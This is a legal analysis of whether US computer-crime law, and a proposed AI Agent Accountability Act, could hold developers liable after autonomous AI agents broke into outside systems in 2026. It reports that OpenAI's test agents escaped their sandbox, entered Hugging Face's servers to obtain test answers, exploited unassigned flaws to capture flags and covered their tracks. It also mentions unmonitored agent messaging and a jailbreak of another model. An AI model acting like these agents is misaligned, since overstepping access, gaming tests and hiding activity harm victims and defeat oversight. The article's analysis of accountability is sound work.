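A federal prosecutor who wanted to charge someone over the summer's break-ins would turn first to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Alston & Bird (2026) told clients that a human who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would commit a crime under the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* reached the same conclusion about the Hugging Face breach, supposing a person had carried it out. Both firms thought the position much less clear when the intruder was an AI agent that nobody had directed. The difficulty is the word "intentionally", which appears in every offence that might apply.

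### Four offences and their penalties

The Act is section 1030 of title 18 of the US Code. Several of its offences concern fraud, extortion or national security secrets and are not relevant to the incidents. The table shows the four that might be, based on the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The prison terms are the maximums for a first conviction.

| Offence | Access | Result | Longest prison term |
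| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Intentional, without authorisation or beyond it | Obtaining information | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| Intentional damage, (a)(5)(A) | None needed, but the person must knowingly cause the sending of a program, code or command | Damage, caused intentionally | 10 years with serious harm, otherwise 1 |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional and unauthorised | Damage, caused recklessly | 5 years with serious harm, otherwise 1 |
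| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional and unauthorised | Damage and loss, whatever the person's state of mind about them | 1 year |

The higher maximum for obtaining information applies if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private gain, was furthering another crime or a civil wrong, or took information worth more than $5,000. "Serious harm" in the table includes $5,000 in losses within a year, damage to ten or more computers, physical injury and a threat to public health or safety. Losses include the victim's cost of investigating the intrusion and restoring its systems, so most companies that have to clean up after a hacker will quickly pass $5,000. Repeat offenders face up to 10 or 20 years. Someone who intentionally damages a computer and knowingly or recklessly causes a death can get life in prison. Baker's imagined attack on a city's traffic system could lead to a life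 sentence only if a person had meant to damage the traffic computers.

"Damage" has a narrower meaning in this law than in ordinary speech. It covers any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or of a system, but not a loss of confidentiality. A hacker who copies a company's secrets without changing anything has obtained information but has not caused damage. This matters for Hugging Face because most of its loss was of confidentiality.

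### Reckless damage still requires intentional access

Reckless damage looks like the natural charge for a company that tested a dangerous agent carelessly. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) proposed it on 3 August in *AI Gone Rogue*, a client alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, arguing that a company could be reckless if it told a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately switched off its safeguards and left it even a restricted link to the internet. Michael Zweiback, who once ran the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, seemed to have something similar in mind. He told Tucker that the Justice Department had statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents", and that prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of it.

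But under (a)(5)(B) the recklessness concerns the damage, and a prosecutor must first prove that the defendant got into the computer on purpose. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction on reckless damage, which trial judges in the western states can read to juries, lists intentional access without authorisation as the first element. The offence fits a teenager who breaks into a hospital's network to look around and crashes a server by accident, because he meant to get in. An engineer who carelessly releases a program that then gets into a computer has not committed this crime, even if the carelessness was extreme.

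Congress chose this wording deliberately. The first version of the law, from 1984, punished people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorisation. In 1986 Congress changed the word to "intentionally" in the main access offences, and the Senate committee in charge explained that it wanted to exclude people who got in by mistake, inadvertence or carelessness. Critics essentially accuse OpenAI of careless testing. State attorneys general complained in a letter of 4 August, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), that the company had "failed to confirm" that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated. That is a serious accusation, but it is one of negligence, because OpenAI wanted the isolation to work.

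Cohen and colleagues rely on two cases. One is the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and brought down a good part of the early internet. Morris didn't want to do harm and lost control of the program within hours. The appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law required only that he had intended the access. He had, since he wrote the program to guess passwords and exploit flaws on machines he had no right to use. In the other case, from 2021, owners sued Porsche over a remote software update that damaged their cars. Porsche hadn't intended the damage, but it had sent the update to those cars on purpose.

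Both cases would help a prosecutor against someone who deliberately released a hacking agent onto the internet and was surprised by how far it went, but they wouldn't help much against a company that thought it was attacking its own test machines.

Cohen and colleagues also suggest that victims could sue under the Act by arguing recklessness or foreseeability. But a victim can sue only over a violation of the criminal provisions, so Hugging Face would have the same difficulty proving intent as a prosecutor. Congress also barred suits under the Act for negligent software design. An ordinary negligence claim outside the Act avoids both obstacles, and legal experts quoted in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* expected civil suits to take that form.

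### Who "accesses" a computer when an agent does the work

A court has to decide whose access it was before it can decide whether the access was intentional. On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled on this question in a case between Amazon and Perplexity, an AI company. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, which can buy things on a user's behalf. Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that its AI products could not use Amazon's shop, and told the company again afterwards, but Perplexity carried on. Amazon sued under the CFAA and won an order to stop the Assistant while the case continued.

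The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site. Amazon argued that Perplexity was therefore directing the visit. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a shopper's address at checkout without anyone thinking that Apple has visited the site. Smith (2026), writing for the three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, accepted that neither side's precedents quite fitted, and decided for Perplexity. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the Assistant is "a tool, not a person". The user had accessed Amazon with the tool's help, and Perplexity's servers had never communicated directly with Amazon's.

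The judges also worried that if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon, the customers who told the Assistant to go there might be guilty of helping. They doubted that Congress had meant to make those customers criminals. They cancelled Amazon's temporary order because Amazon's claim would probably fail, but this was not a final judgment. They left open whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as for a civil wrong, and whether a developer might control an agent so closely that the developer itself gains entry.

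The ruling may well protect developers when a customer's agent strays, but it helps OpenAI much less over Hugging Face. Perplexity succeeded because a customer was using its tool to access Amazon. The Hugging Face incident involved no such customer, since OpenAI's staff started the test runs for OpenAI's own purposes. If the user of a tool is the one who accesses a computer, then OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers.

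OpenAI could still use another part of the reasoning. If an agent is a tool, its written plans are no more anyone's intentions than a satnav's route is. A prosecutor who relies on the ruling to argue that OpenAI entered Hugging Face's servers can't easily also argue that the agent had its own intent to do so. Because the Act is mainly a criminal statute, courts read its words the same way in civil and criminal cases, and Smith applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. A prosecutor with a new theory about AI agents would have to overcome that rule.

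### The Hugging Face breach, element by element

Most of the case against OpenAI as a company would be straightforward. The Act's definition of a person includes corporations. Hugging Face's servers are "protected computers", a term that covers any computer used in interstate commerce and so nearly everything on the internet. Nobody with authority over those servers had given OpenAI permission to enter them, and finding credentials that a user has left exposed does not count as authorisation. The agents obtained information, including internal credentials and four private code repositories. If a jury valued this at more than $5,000, the offence would carry up to five years in prison for an individual. A prosecutor could reach the same maximum by arguing that OpenAI sought a commercial advantage, because it tests models in order to sell them, though one of the two models tested was never meant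 for release.

Damage is probably only slightly harder to prove. The agents altered a private code repository, which impairs the integrity of data even though the change never reached a release. A prosecutor might also argue that an outsider's full control of a server impairs the server's integrity. Hugging Face's costs in responding would count as loss.

The remaining element is intent, and the case nearly fails on it. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to break into computers, but only test machines that the company had the right to attack. To convict OpenAI of obtaining information, a prosecutor would have to show that an employee meant the agents to enter somebody else's system. Combining what different employees knew, as the court allowed in the Bank of New England case, doesn't prove that intent. Someone who had seen every warning up to early July would have known that the agents were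 hard to contain, but would not have known that they were going to enter Hugging Face's systems, let alone have wanted them to.

The timing also weakens the case for prosecution, because the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July and OpenAI's alarm did not go off until the 19th. If an engineer had seen on the 12th where the agents were and let them continue because the results were interesting, the company would from then on have been knowingly using a computer it had no right to use, and its earlier innocence would not have helped much. A prosecutor with a subpoena would therefore look for any message from those three days and any sign that staff had noticed the two occasions in May when agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials, neither of which appears in OpenAI's published account.

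Each of these steps is harder in a case against an executive. Altman would not be treated as having accessed Hugging Face's servers just because his company did, so a prosecutor would first need a rule that made the company's act his. The prosecutor would then have to prove that he personally intended the agents to access those servers. A chief executive who had approved the tests, known that the filters were off and told everyone to hurry might be badly at fault, but he would not be guilty under this Act unless he had meant the agents to enter an outsider's computer.

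A prosecution over the Anthropic break-ins would fail for the same reason, and more clearly, because Anthropic's staff believed that the agents had no internet connection. The incidents involving government websites raise the question of a slightly different offence. Under (a)(3), a person who intentionally enters a non-public federal computer without authorisation can get up to a year in prison, even if they take no information. Agents that read public pages on the Securities and Exchange Commission's sites did not do this. The conduct Anthropic disclosed in October, in which Claude exploited flaws to run commands on some websites, is closer to this offence, but the prosecutor would again have to find a person who intended the entry.

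### Causing a crime through an innocent agent

Under a general rule of federal criminal law, section 2(b) of title 18, anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" is as guilty as if they had done it themselves, provided it would have been a crime for them or another person to do it directly. The intermediary can be innocent. The official notes to the section, reprinted in the U.S. Code (2011), describe someone who causes part of a crime through an "innocent agent or instrumentality". Congress did not have software in mind when it added the section in 1948, but "instrumentality" describes an AI agent well. The Ninth Circuit's *4.2 Aiding and Abetting (18 U.S.C. § 2(b))*, another model jury instruction, applies the rule to a defendant who "puts in motion" an essential element of the offence, and OpenAI's staff did put the agents in motion.

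Section 2(b) could therefore deal with the problem that no human at OpenAI typed the commands, but prosecutors would still have to prove that the defendant had the required intent. In one drug case, a man named McGee arranged for a woman to carry what he believed was PCP. She didn't know what she was carrying, and McGee argued on appeal that he could not have caused her to commit a crime she did not intend to commit. The judges disagreed, in an opinion published by FindLaw, because her state of mind did not matter. The government had to prove that McGee himself had the mental state the drug offence required, and he had it.

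In the July incidents, the agents' reasoning looks guilty, while the humans who started them had a lawful aim. This is nearly the reverse of the cases section 2(b) fits best. The section would work very well against a criminal who told an agent to break into a named company, and it would also work against an executive who gave the same order and hoped the software would take the blame.

Ordinary aiding and abetting is no better a basis for prosecution, because it normally requires another person who is guilty of the crime, and an AI agent can't be. The accused must also have acted with the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, according to the legal analysis site Just Security, so knowledge alone is not enough. A conspiracy charge would need an agreement to commit the crime, and an agreement among OpenAI's agents over their message channel would not count.

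California's hacking law is a closer fit because it punishes a person who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or "causes [it] to be accessed". A state prosecutor could therefore focus on the people who started the tests, without having to argue about who entered the computers. The prosecutor would still have to prove that those people acted knowingly, and in the Perplexity case Smith reached the same conclusion on Amazon's state claim as on its federal one.

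### Whether repetition or wilful blindness can supply knowledge

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, told Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, that only the first company whose agents broke into a system could say it hadn't known what they might do. After a second, third or fourth case, he said, another break-in would be "at a minimum knowing".

This argument is stronger for future incidents than for those of the summer. The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July had all happened before it began its search on the 23rd, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic did not know about any of them at the time, so it could not have learned from them. From August onwards every developer knew what could happen, and one that repeated July's mistakes in December would have a much weaker defence before a jury.

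OpenAI arguably had its own notice earlier. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* points to the research paper that introduced ExploitGym, the hacking test in the July breach. The paper came out on 11 May, and its sixteen authors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It reported that agents looked for weaknesses other than the ones they had been assigned. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 of the hidden flags, but only 120 counted, because it had captured the other 90 by exploiting different flaws. The blogger overstates the paper in concluding that OpenAI itself had said this could happen, since finding another way into a test machine is very different from breaking into another company. But the paper does show that people at OpenAI knew these agents would not keep to their assigned weaknesses on this test.

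Even so, knowing that agents sometimes break out is different from knowing that a particular run will. A haulage firm knows that some of its drivers will crash this year, but it doesn't knowingly cause a crash each time it sends out a lorry. The Act requires intentional access, whereas Kajunju describes a growing awareness of a risk, which is the core of recklessness. His argument would be very strong under a statute that punished reckless testing.

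Wilful blindness is the other way to prove knowledge that a defendant denies having, and OpenAI's missing monitors are the best evidence for it. An email showing that a manager declined to switch on the monitors because of what they might find would seriously weaken the company's defence, but nothing published suggests that this happened. OpenAI seems never to have run the monitors on these tests, so their absence is hard to explain as a reaction to the warnings of May and June. Wilful blindness also stands in only for knowledge, so it could help to prove that someone knew an access was unauthorised, but it would not prove that they intended the access.

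### Treating the agent as an employee

At a Senate hearing at the end of September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the Hugging Face breach would make them read like an indictment containing "the defendant's own confession of guilt", as Johnson reports.

Ohm is right about how the document would read if the agents were employees. More than 700 employees would escape from a locked office, break into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, discuss whether this was allowed and cover their tracks. Each would have intended to enter Hugging Face's systems, and a federal court could attribute their crimes to OpenAI. The comparison is a powerful argument that the law should cover these incidents. It does not show that the law already does, because it assumes the one thing missing from the real case, a human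 being with a guilty mind.

If 700 employees had done all this without telling their chief executive, a prosecutor could charge the employees and the company, but would need separate evidence against the chief executive.

Legal scholars have tried to justify the substitution. Diamantis would have courts treat a company's AI as they treat its employees. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a legal fiction called Operational Agency for AI systems that act with great independence but are not legal persons. The law often uses such fictions, including the corporation. But a judge who adopted a new one to convict a defendant would be extending a criminal statute to conduct that Congress had not described, which the rule of lenity exists to discourage. The defendant could also argue, somewhat reasonably, that it had no warning in July 2026 that the law would treat its software like an employee.

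Two former Justice Department officials doubt that the current Act fits these incidents. Kiran Raj told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies had been trying to do this. Leonard Bailey, who led the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current Act. Zweiback is more open to a prosecution, but he was speaking generally about companies whose agents cause substantial damage, and he did not explain how he would prove intentional access. Raj and Bailey have the stronger argument on the text of the Act.

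### The Justice Department's own rules

Even if a judge were willing to stretch the CFAA's meaning, a prosecutor would still have to meet the Justice Department's conditions. *9-48.000*, the part of the department's manual for prosecutors that covers the CFAA, allows a charge of access "without authorization" only if the defendant had no permission from anyone entitled to give it and knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. The prosecution must also serve the department's goals of protecting privacy and cybersecurity. Local prosecutors must consult the specialist computer crime section before bringing a charge.

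The manual suggests ways of proving what a defendant knew, such as security measures meant to keep people out, a letter telling the defendant to stay away, or the defendant's own words. If the agent were the defendant, its note that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" would be strong evidence. But the knowledge requirement nearly rules out a case against the humans, because someone who doesn't know that any access is taking place can't know the facts that make it unauthorised.

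OpenAI might also point out that the manual tells prosecutors to decline cases over good-faith security research, but it would probably not qualify. The protection covers people who enter a computer solely to test or fix a security flaw, take care to avoid harm, and use what they learn mainly to make that kind of computer, or its users, safer. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and the agents entered Hugging Face to get the answers. Its better defence is that no human at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face.

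Other factors in the manual favour a prosecution, including the need for deterrence in a new area of criminal activity and the use of novel techniques. The effect on the victim also counts, and Hugging Face has shown little interest in pursuing the matter. But these factors help prosecutors choose among cases they can prove, and can't make up for a missing element of the offence. The manual is internal guidance, last updated in May 2022, and defendants can't enforce it in court. The department can change it at any time but has no power to change the Act.

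### The executive order, the FBI and the attorney general

On 2 June, five weeks before the breach, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the attorney general to "prioritize the enforcement" of the CFAA against anyone who uses AI to enter or damage a computer illegally. Cohen and colleagues, quoting the order, say this includes using AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a later crime. They warn that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face a risk of criminal liability that did not exist a few months earlier.

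The warning is prudent advice for clients, but it overstates what a presidential order can do. A president can tell prosecutors which crimes to pursue first but can't create new ones. The order most clearly targets criminals who direct an agent at a victim's computer. It applies to people who use AI "to illegally access" computers, so it leaves open whether a company whose agent escaped has done anything illegal.

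Kash Patel, the FBI director, made a similar distinction in September. At a congressional hearing, Senator Josh Hawley questioned him about the break-ins, which Patel called "the new frontier". According to Tucker, Patel said the bureau should spend its resources on people who create rogue models intending to commit a crime. He added that it could not punish people who had lawfully created something that a criminal then took and changed. The July incidents fit neither description, since OpenAI built its models lawfully and no criminal took them. Still, Patel's remark about resources suggests that the bureau would want evidence of a criminal purpose before pursuing a case, and no one has found any in the July incidents.

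Todd Blanche, the attorney general, was less specific. He said the department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate "anyone associated with AI" who broke the criminal law. This commits him to very little, because the dispute is about whether anyone broke the law.

### Investigations and charges by December 2026

According to the legal news site Above the Law, Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it first detected the intruder. It did not yet know that the intruder was OpenAI's. Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* that the FBI declined to comment on the case two days after OpenAI's disclosure. On 24 September Tucker wrote that the bureau had not publicly announced any investigation of the incidents. That still seems to have been true in early December, and there was no sign of a federal charge against any of the four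 companies or anyone who works for them.

There is no publicly known federal criminal case against executives at the four companies. An investigation could still be under way, since these often run for months or years without an announcement, and the law requires prosecutors to keep grand jury proceedings secret.

Most reports that OpenAI is "under investigation" concern inquiries other than a criminal hacking case. Kapko (2026) reports in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Senator Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called decisions by the company's leadership "reckless". A Senate inquiry can obtain documents, embarrass the company and refer evidence to prosecutors, but senators can't charge anyone. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach to find out whether it had violated the state's consumer protection laws, according to Kanchwala (2026), in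 *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Florida's investigation is criminal, but it began in April, before the breach, and concerns a deadly shooting at Florida State University, according to Burg (2026), in *OpenAI Under Criminal Investigation*.

Federal prosecutors generally have five years from the date of a crime to bring a charge. That period runs until July 2031 for the Hugging Face breach, well into the next president's term. That president's attorney general may take a different view of regulating through prosecution.

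## The Hawley–Murphy bill and the Senate hearing on rogue agents

Congress could remove the difficulty over intent by changing the hacking law, as two senators have proposed. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, the day after Hawley chaired a hearing on the break-ins. Their bill would amend the CFAA so that developers and operators could face prosecution as well as lawsuits when an AI agent hacks someone. Prosecutors could use it only for later incidents, not the summer's, because the Constitution forbids Congress to criminalize an act after the fact.

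Reports differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) states that they had, while *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* (LaCasse) states that they had announced plans to do so. The opening of Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, uses the word "announced". A bill receives its number when a senator introduces it, and none of this coverage gives one. The bill is easy to confuse with S. 5051, the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. Warner cited the breach, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), but his bill's full title refers to access, gatekeepers and "nondiscriminatory transfer", not liability.

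### What developers and operators would be liable for

A detailed description of the terms comes from 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Chinese-language article for a Taiwanese news site, compiled from foreign press reports. Some of the English wording may have shifted on the way, and in a criminal statute single words matter. The article lists three main provisions:

- A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was able to hack.
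- An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking.
- The US attorney general and the state attorneys general could bring cases against developers and operators who commit hacking offences under the CFAA, or who attempt or conspire to commit them.

Hawley had described the plan slightly differently on 29 September. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he said it would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. It would also make clear that the criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to anyone who deploys an agent to commit a crime. The hacking provision would change little for criminals who use agents, because a person who tells an agent to break into a company's server is already guilty of hacking.

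The provision on developers is the radical one. If 葉 has the terms right, "reckless design" is a poor description of it, because "should have known" is the language of negligence. A prosecutor would have to show only that the company knew or should have known its agent could hack, which is much easier than showing the same about the agent's potential to escape. Every leading developer knows its models can hack because it tests them for this before release. The trial would therefore be almost entirely about whether the safeguards were reasonable.

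Federal courts are wary of convicting people for carelessness. In 2015 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Anthony Elonis, who had posted violent messages about his estranged wife on Facebook, because the jury had to find only that a reasonable person would see them as threats. But the statute in that case didn't specify a state of mind. When Congress expressly makes negligence enough for a conviction, as it did for some water pollution offences, courts generally apply the law as written. A judge might still ask whether "reasonable safeguards" means ordinary care or whether a conviction requires a gross failure. The bill's supporters would be wise to settle that in the text.

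A negligence standard has one clear advantage over a recklessness standard, under which a developer can benefit from not reading its agents' transcripts. Negligence covers what the developer should have known, which removes most of that benefit. A company that skipped the tests for hacking ability would be no better off in court, and the decision to skip them might itself look unreasonable.

The provision on operators is harder to interpret. Recklessness is a human state of mind, and if the word applies to the agent, a court would have to decide what the software was aware of. Anthropic's statement in September that its models had behaved recklessly might then become evidence in a criminal trial. Hawley's version, in which the user deploys the agent recklessly, is more workable. It also holds developers and operators to the same standard, while the terms 葉 lists require more awareness from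 an operator than from a developer. Under either version, a small firm that rents an agent and follows the instructions would be fairly safe.

Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official who would not bring a charge under the present Act, told Johnson that even an amendment might not help, since laws like the CFAA are supposed to be "technology neutral". Under the bill, carelessness with an AI agent would be a crime, but carelessly releasing an ordinary self-copying program would not. The drafters could partly meet this objection by making the offence cover any software that chooses its own targets, but they would then have to exclude the automatic scanners that much of the security industry sells.

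It is also unclear what reasonable safeguards would mean for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't monitor how they use the model. According to 葉, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, had signed a letter asking policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen defences. Anthropic's Dario Amodei doubted this. The British security firm Mindgard got Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information on topics including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Read strictly, the bill might make it a crime to release any capable open-weight model that somebody later used for hacking. American prosecutors could enforce that far more easily against Meta or Nvidia than against Moonshot.

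### Executives and prison sentences

Murphy's remarks on the bill were tougher than its terms. He said hacking is a crime, the companies responsible and their senior executives must be punished, and executives might even go to prison if their products do damage. But the provisions 葉 lists do not mention executives. They refer to developers and operators, and a developer is normally a company, which can't be imprisoned.

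Prosecutors could still charge an executive directly under the bill if its definition of "developer" includes individuals who design or direct the building of an agent. Under a negligence standard, they would not need to prove that anybody had told Altman about the warnings of May and June. They could argue that a careful chief executive would have asked whether the most dangerous tests had monitors. Convicting an executive on that basis would be a very large change from present law. The same definition of "developer" might also expose the engineers who built the sandbox, and they would be easier to convict because the logs would record their part in the failure.

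If the definition covers only companies, prosecutors would have to rely on the general rules about helping or agreeing to commit a crime. These fit a negligence offence badly, because people can't really agree to be careless. A short clause on officers who approve a test without reasonable safeguards would solve the problem, and the senators will show whether they mean what Murphy said about jail by including it in the final text or leaving it out.

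The coverage mentions no new prison terms, so sentences would presumably follow the CFAA's existing scale. The maximum for a first conviction of damaging a computer is mostly between one and ten years, and an offence based on negligence would most naturally fall near the bottom of that range. A judge could give a convicted executive probation instead of prison.

The general federal limit on fines for a company convicted of a felony is $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the crime if that is higher. Such a fine would have little effect on OpenAI. A court could also put the company on probation and require it to monitor every hacking test, which might do more good than the fine. A convicted company could also lose government contracts.

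### A second Hugging Face breach under the bill

A prosecution over the events of July 2026 fails under the present Act because nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. If the same events happened after the bill became law, intent wouldn't matter. OpenAI was both developer and operator, and it knew its agents could hack because it was measuring how well they did it. The jury would have to decide whether the company's safeguards were reasonable.

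The prosecutor would begin with the monitors, which OpenAI had built and was using elsewhere but had not turned on for these tests. They could have read the traffic on the unauthorised message board, where more than 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's figures in Davis Wright Tremaine's account. The prosecutor would then turn to the decision to resume testing on 7 July, two days after staff found that agents had taken over an internal server. OpenAI would answer that it had built a sandbox, closed the escape routes it knew of, and lost control through a flaw nobody had discovered. The need to measure the models' abilities would excuse the missing filters but not the missing monitors, and a jury could well convict the company.

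Anthropic would also be at risk, although its staff had no warnings and believed the tests were offline. It knew Claude could hack, and its main safeguard was a network setting that nobody had checked. If the bill required recklessness, as Hawley's description implies, Anthropic would probably be safe. With "should have known" in the text, it could be convicted alongside OpenAI, and the important difference between the two cases would affect only sentencing.

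The bill could also let Hugging Face sue under the CFAA without proving that anyone intended the break-in. Congress has barred CFAA lawsuits for negligent software design, and failing to design reasonable safeguards is very close to that. To make developers liable to victims, the bill would have to repeal the bar or make an exception for AI agents.

Neither change would bring Altman much closer to prison unless the definition of a developer covered him personally.

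### The hearing of 30 September

Hawley chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, which held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks", according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026). The witnesses were Ohm, the Georgetown law professor; Chris Painter of METR; Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour; Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, of the AI Futures Project.

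Altman did not attend the hearing. Hawley said he had declined an invitation. OpenAI replied that the invitation had arrived the previous Friday, the day it disclosed its agents' use of government websites. It added that it had held dozens of meetings with members of both parties in recent weeks and wanted federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". Five days is short notice, but Altman's lawyers would have had good reason to keep him away in any case. He would have been answering questions under oath about what he knew in early July, which is the evidence a prosecutor lacks. Hawley had also sent him a letter asking him to answer 16 questions about the breach by 1 October, according to IAPP.

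Hawley argued that agents are a product, and that if a company makes one recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible". He had been making this argument since at least September 2025, when he and the Democrat Richard Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act. The act would classify AI systems as products so that people harmed by them could bring product liability claims, as Hawley's office explained in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. According to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, the US attorney general, a state attorney general, an individual or a class of individuals could sue. A deployer would be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

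Product liability is a sensible model for an agent that a company has sold, but it fits the summer's break-ins badly. It generally applies to businesses that sell or distribute a defective product, and in July OpenAI was testing its agents in-house. It is also a branch of civil law. A manufacturer that sells a dangerous car pays the people the car injures, and its executives go to prison only if prosecutors prove a separate crime. Hawley uses the word "reckless", which belongs to criminal law, but he doesn't explain how he gets from compensation to punishment.

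Ohm said that criminal law had a place, but that hacking laws written for human offenders could fail where prosecutors must prove intent. He was more cautious here than he might have seemed when he remarked that OpenAI's reports read like a confession. He was much more optimistic about existing law in civil cases. He pointed to the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices and to state tort law, which covers lawsuits over injuries and which he praised as "flexible and adaptable".

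LaCasse reports that Ohm also asked Congress to amend the CFAA so that people could sue AI developers and deployers for damage and losses when an agent carries out a cyberattack. He also recommended strict civil liability for serious physical injury or death linked to an AI-related cyber incident. Even a careful company would have to pay compensation, but nobody would go to jail. This strict liability would be limited to serious injury or death, and none of the 2026 break-ins is known to have injured anyone.

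Several senators from both parties pushed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. But most of Hawley's fellow Republicans on the subcommittee were closer to the position of President Trump, who has urged restraint on regulation so that the United States can compete with China. Rick Scott of Florida said repeatedly that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to destroy the American way of life. Joni Ernst of Iowa acknowledged people's fears about the technology but said, "What we don't want to do is fall behind China." Ashley Moody of Florida was more interested in fraud, harm to children and possible rules on reporting incidents.

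The concern about China would be a strong objection to a ban on training powerful models. It is a weaker objection to requiring companies to contain and monitor agents they have told to hack, because OpenAI already had the monitors and Anthropic's mistake was a network setting. Liability could still slow American companies if nervous lawyers delayed harmless tests. Kokotajlo thought that requiring American developers to put fewer resources into AI that improves itself would also slow Chinese progress.

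Democrats put more weight on mandatory safety standards and reviews. They wanted the government to act before a break-in, whereas criminal liability takes effect only afterwards. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, said Congress could not simply rely on companies' voluntary commitments, which might be "just empty declarations". Ruben Gallego of Arizona noted that there was no duty to report rogue models and no common way to shut them down. Blumenthal asked for support for another Hawley bill, which would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI and assess the risk of incidents such as a loss of control.

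The witnesses' technical proposals would also matter for prosecutions, though the witnesses did not offer them for that purpose. Painter called for companies to disclose more about their models' abilities and about incidents. Kokotajlo wanted outsiders to see companies' incident logs. Hobbhahn asked that independent researchers get the same access as employees, and that companies be required to preserve an agent's written reasoning in a form people can read. He warned that within 12 months models might develop a language humans can't understand. Each measure would leave a record of what the agent did and when somebody at the company could have noticed. The public knows about OpenAI's May and June warnings largely because OpenAI chose to publish them, and a company that expected prosecution might publish less.

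### Lawsuits in place of new rules

The Trump administration also talks about making AI companies answer for harm, but through civil suits. According to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws work better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was for "the creators" to be liable for what they build. This position leaves little room for exempting AI companies from liability.

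The administration has not been entirely consistent. An earlier White House framework recommended that states not hold developers liable for other people's unlawful use of their models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. The recommendation wouldn't have shielded OpenAI or Anthropic from liability for the summer's break-ins, because no outsider was using the models unlawfully. It could matter a great deal once customers run the same agents, because developers and customers would each have a reason to blame the other.

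Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, seems close to Bessent's view. He insisted in September that AI systems are only tools, which implies that responsibility stays with the company. Some of the experts Johnson interviewed thought the commission could treat agents' hacking as an unfair or deceptive trade practice and fine the developers. For a first violation of the general ban on unfair practices, however, the commission usually has to obtain an order telling the company to change its conduct, and can seek a fine only if the company breaks the order.

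Lawsuits would not cover every case either. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, on acts by agents that would be criminal if a human committed them: "And yet no one could be liable under current law." This is too pessimistic about the Hugging Face breach, because there is good evidence that OpenAI was careless, and a negligence claim needs little more than carelessness and harm. Weil's point is stronger when a company took every reasonable precaution and its agent still did damage.

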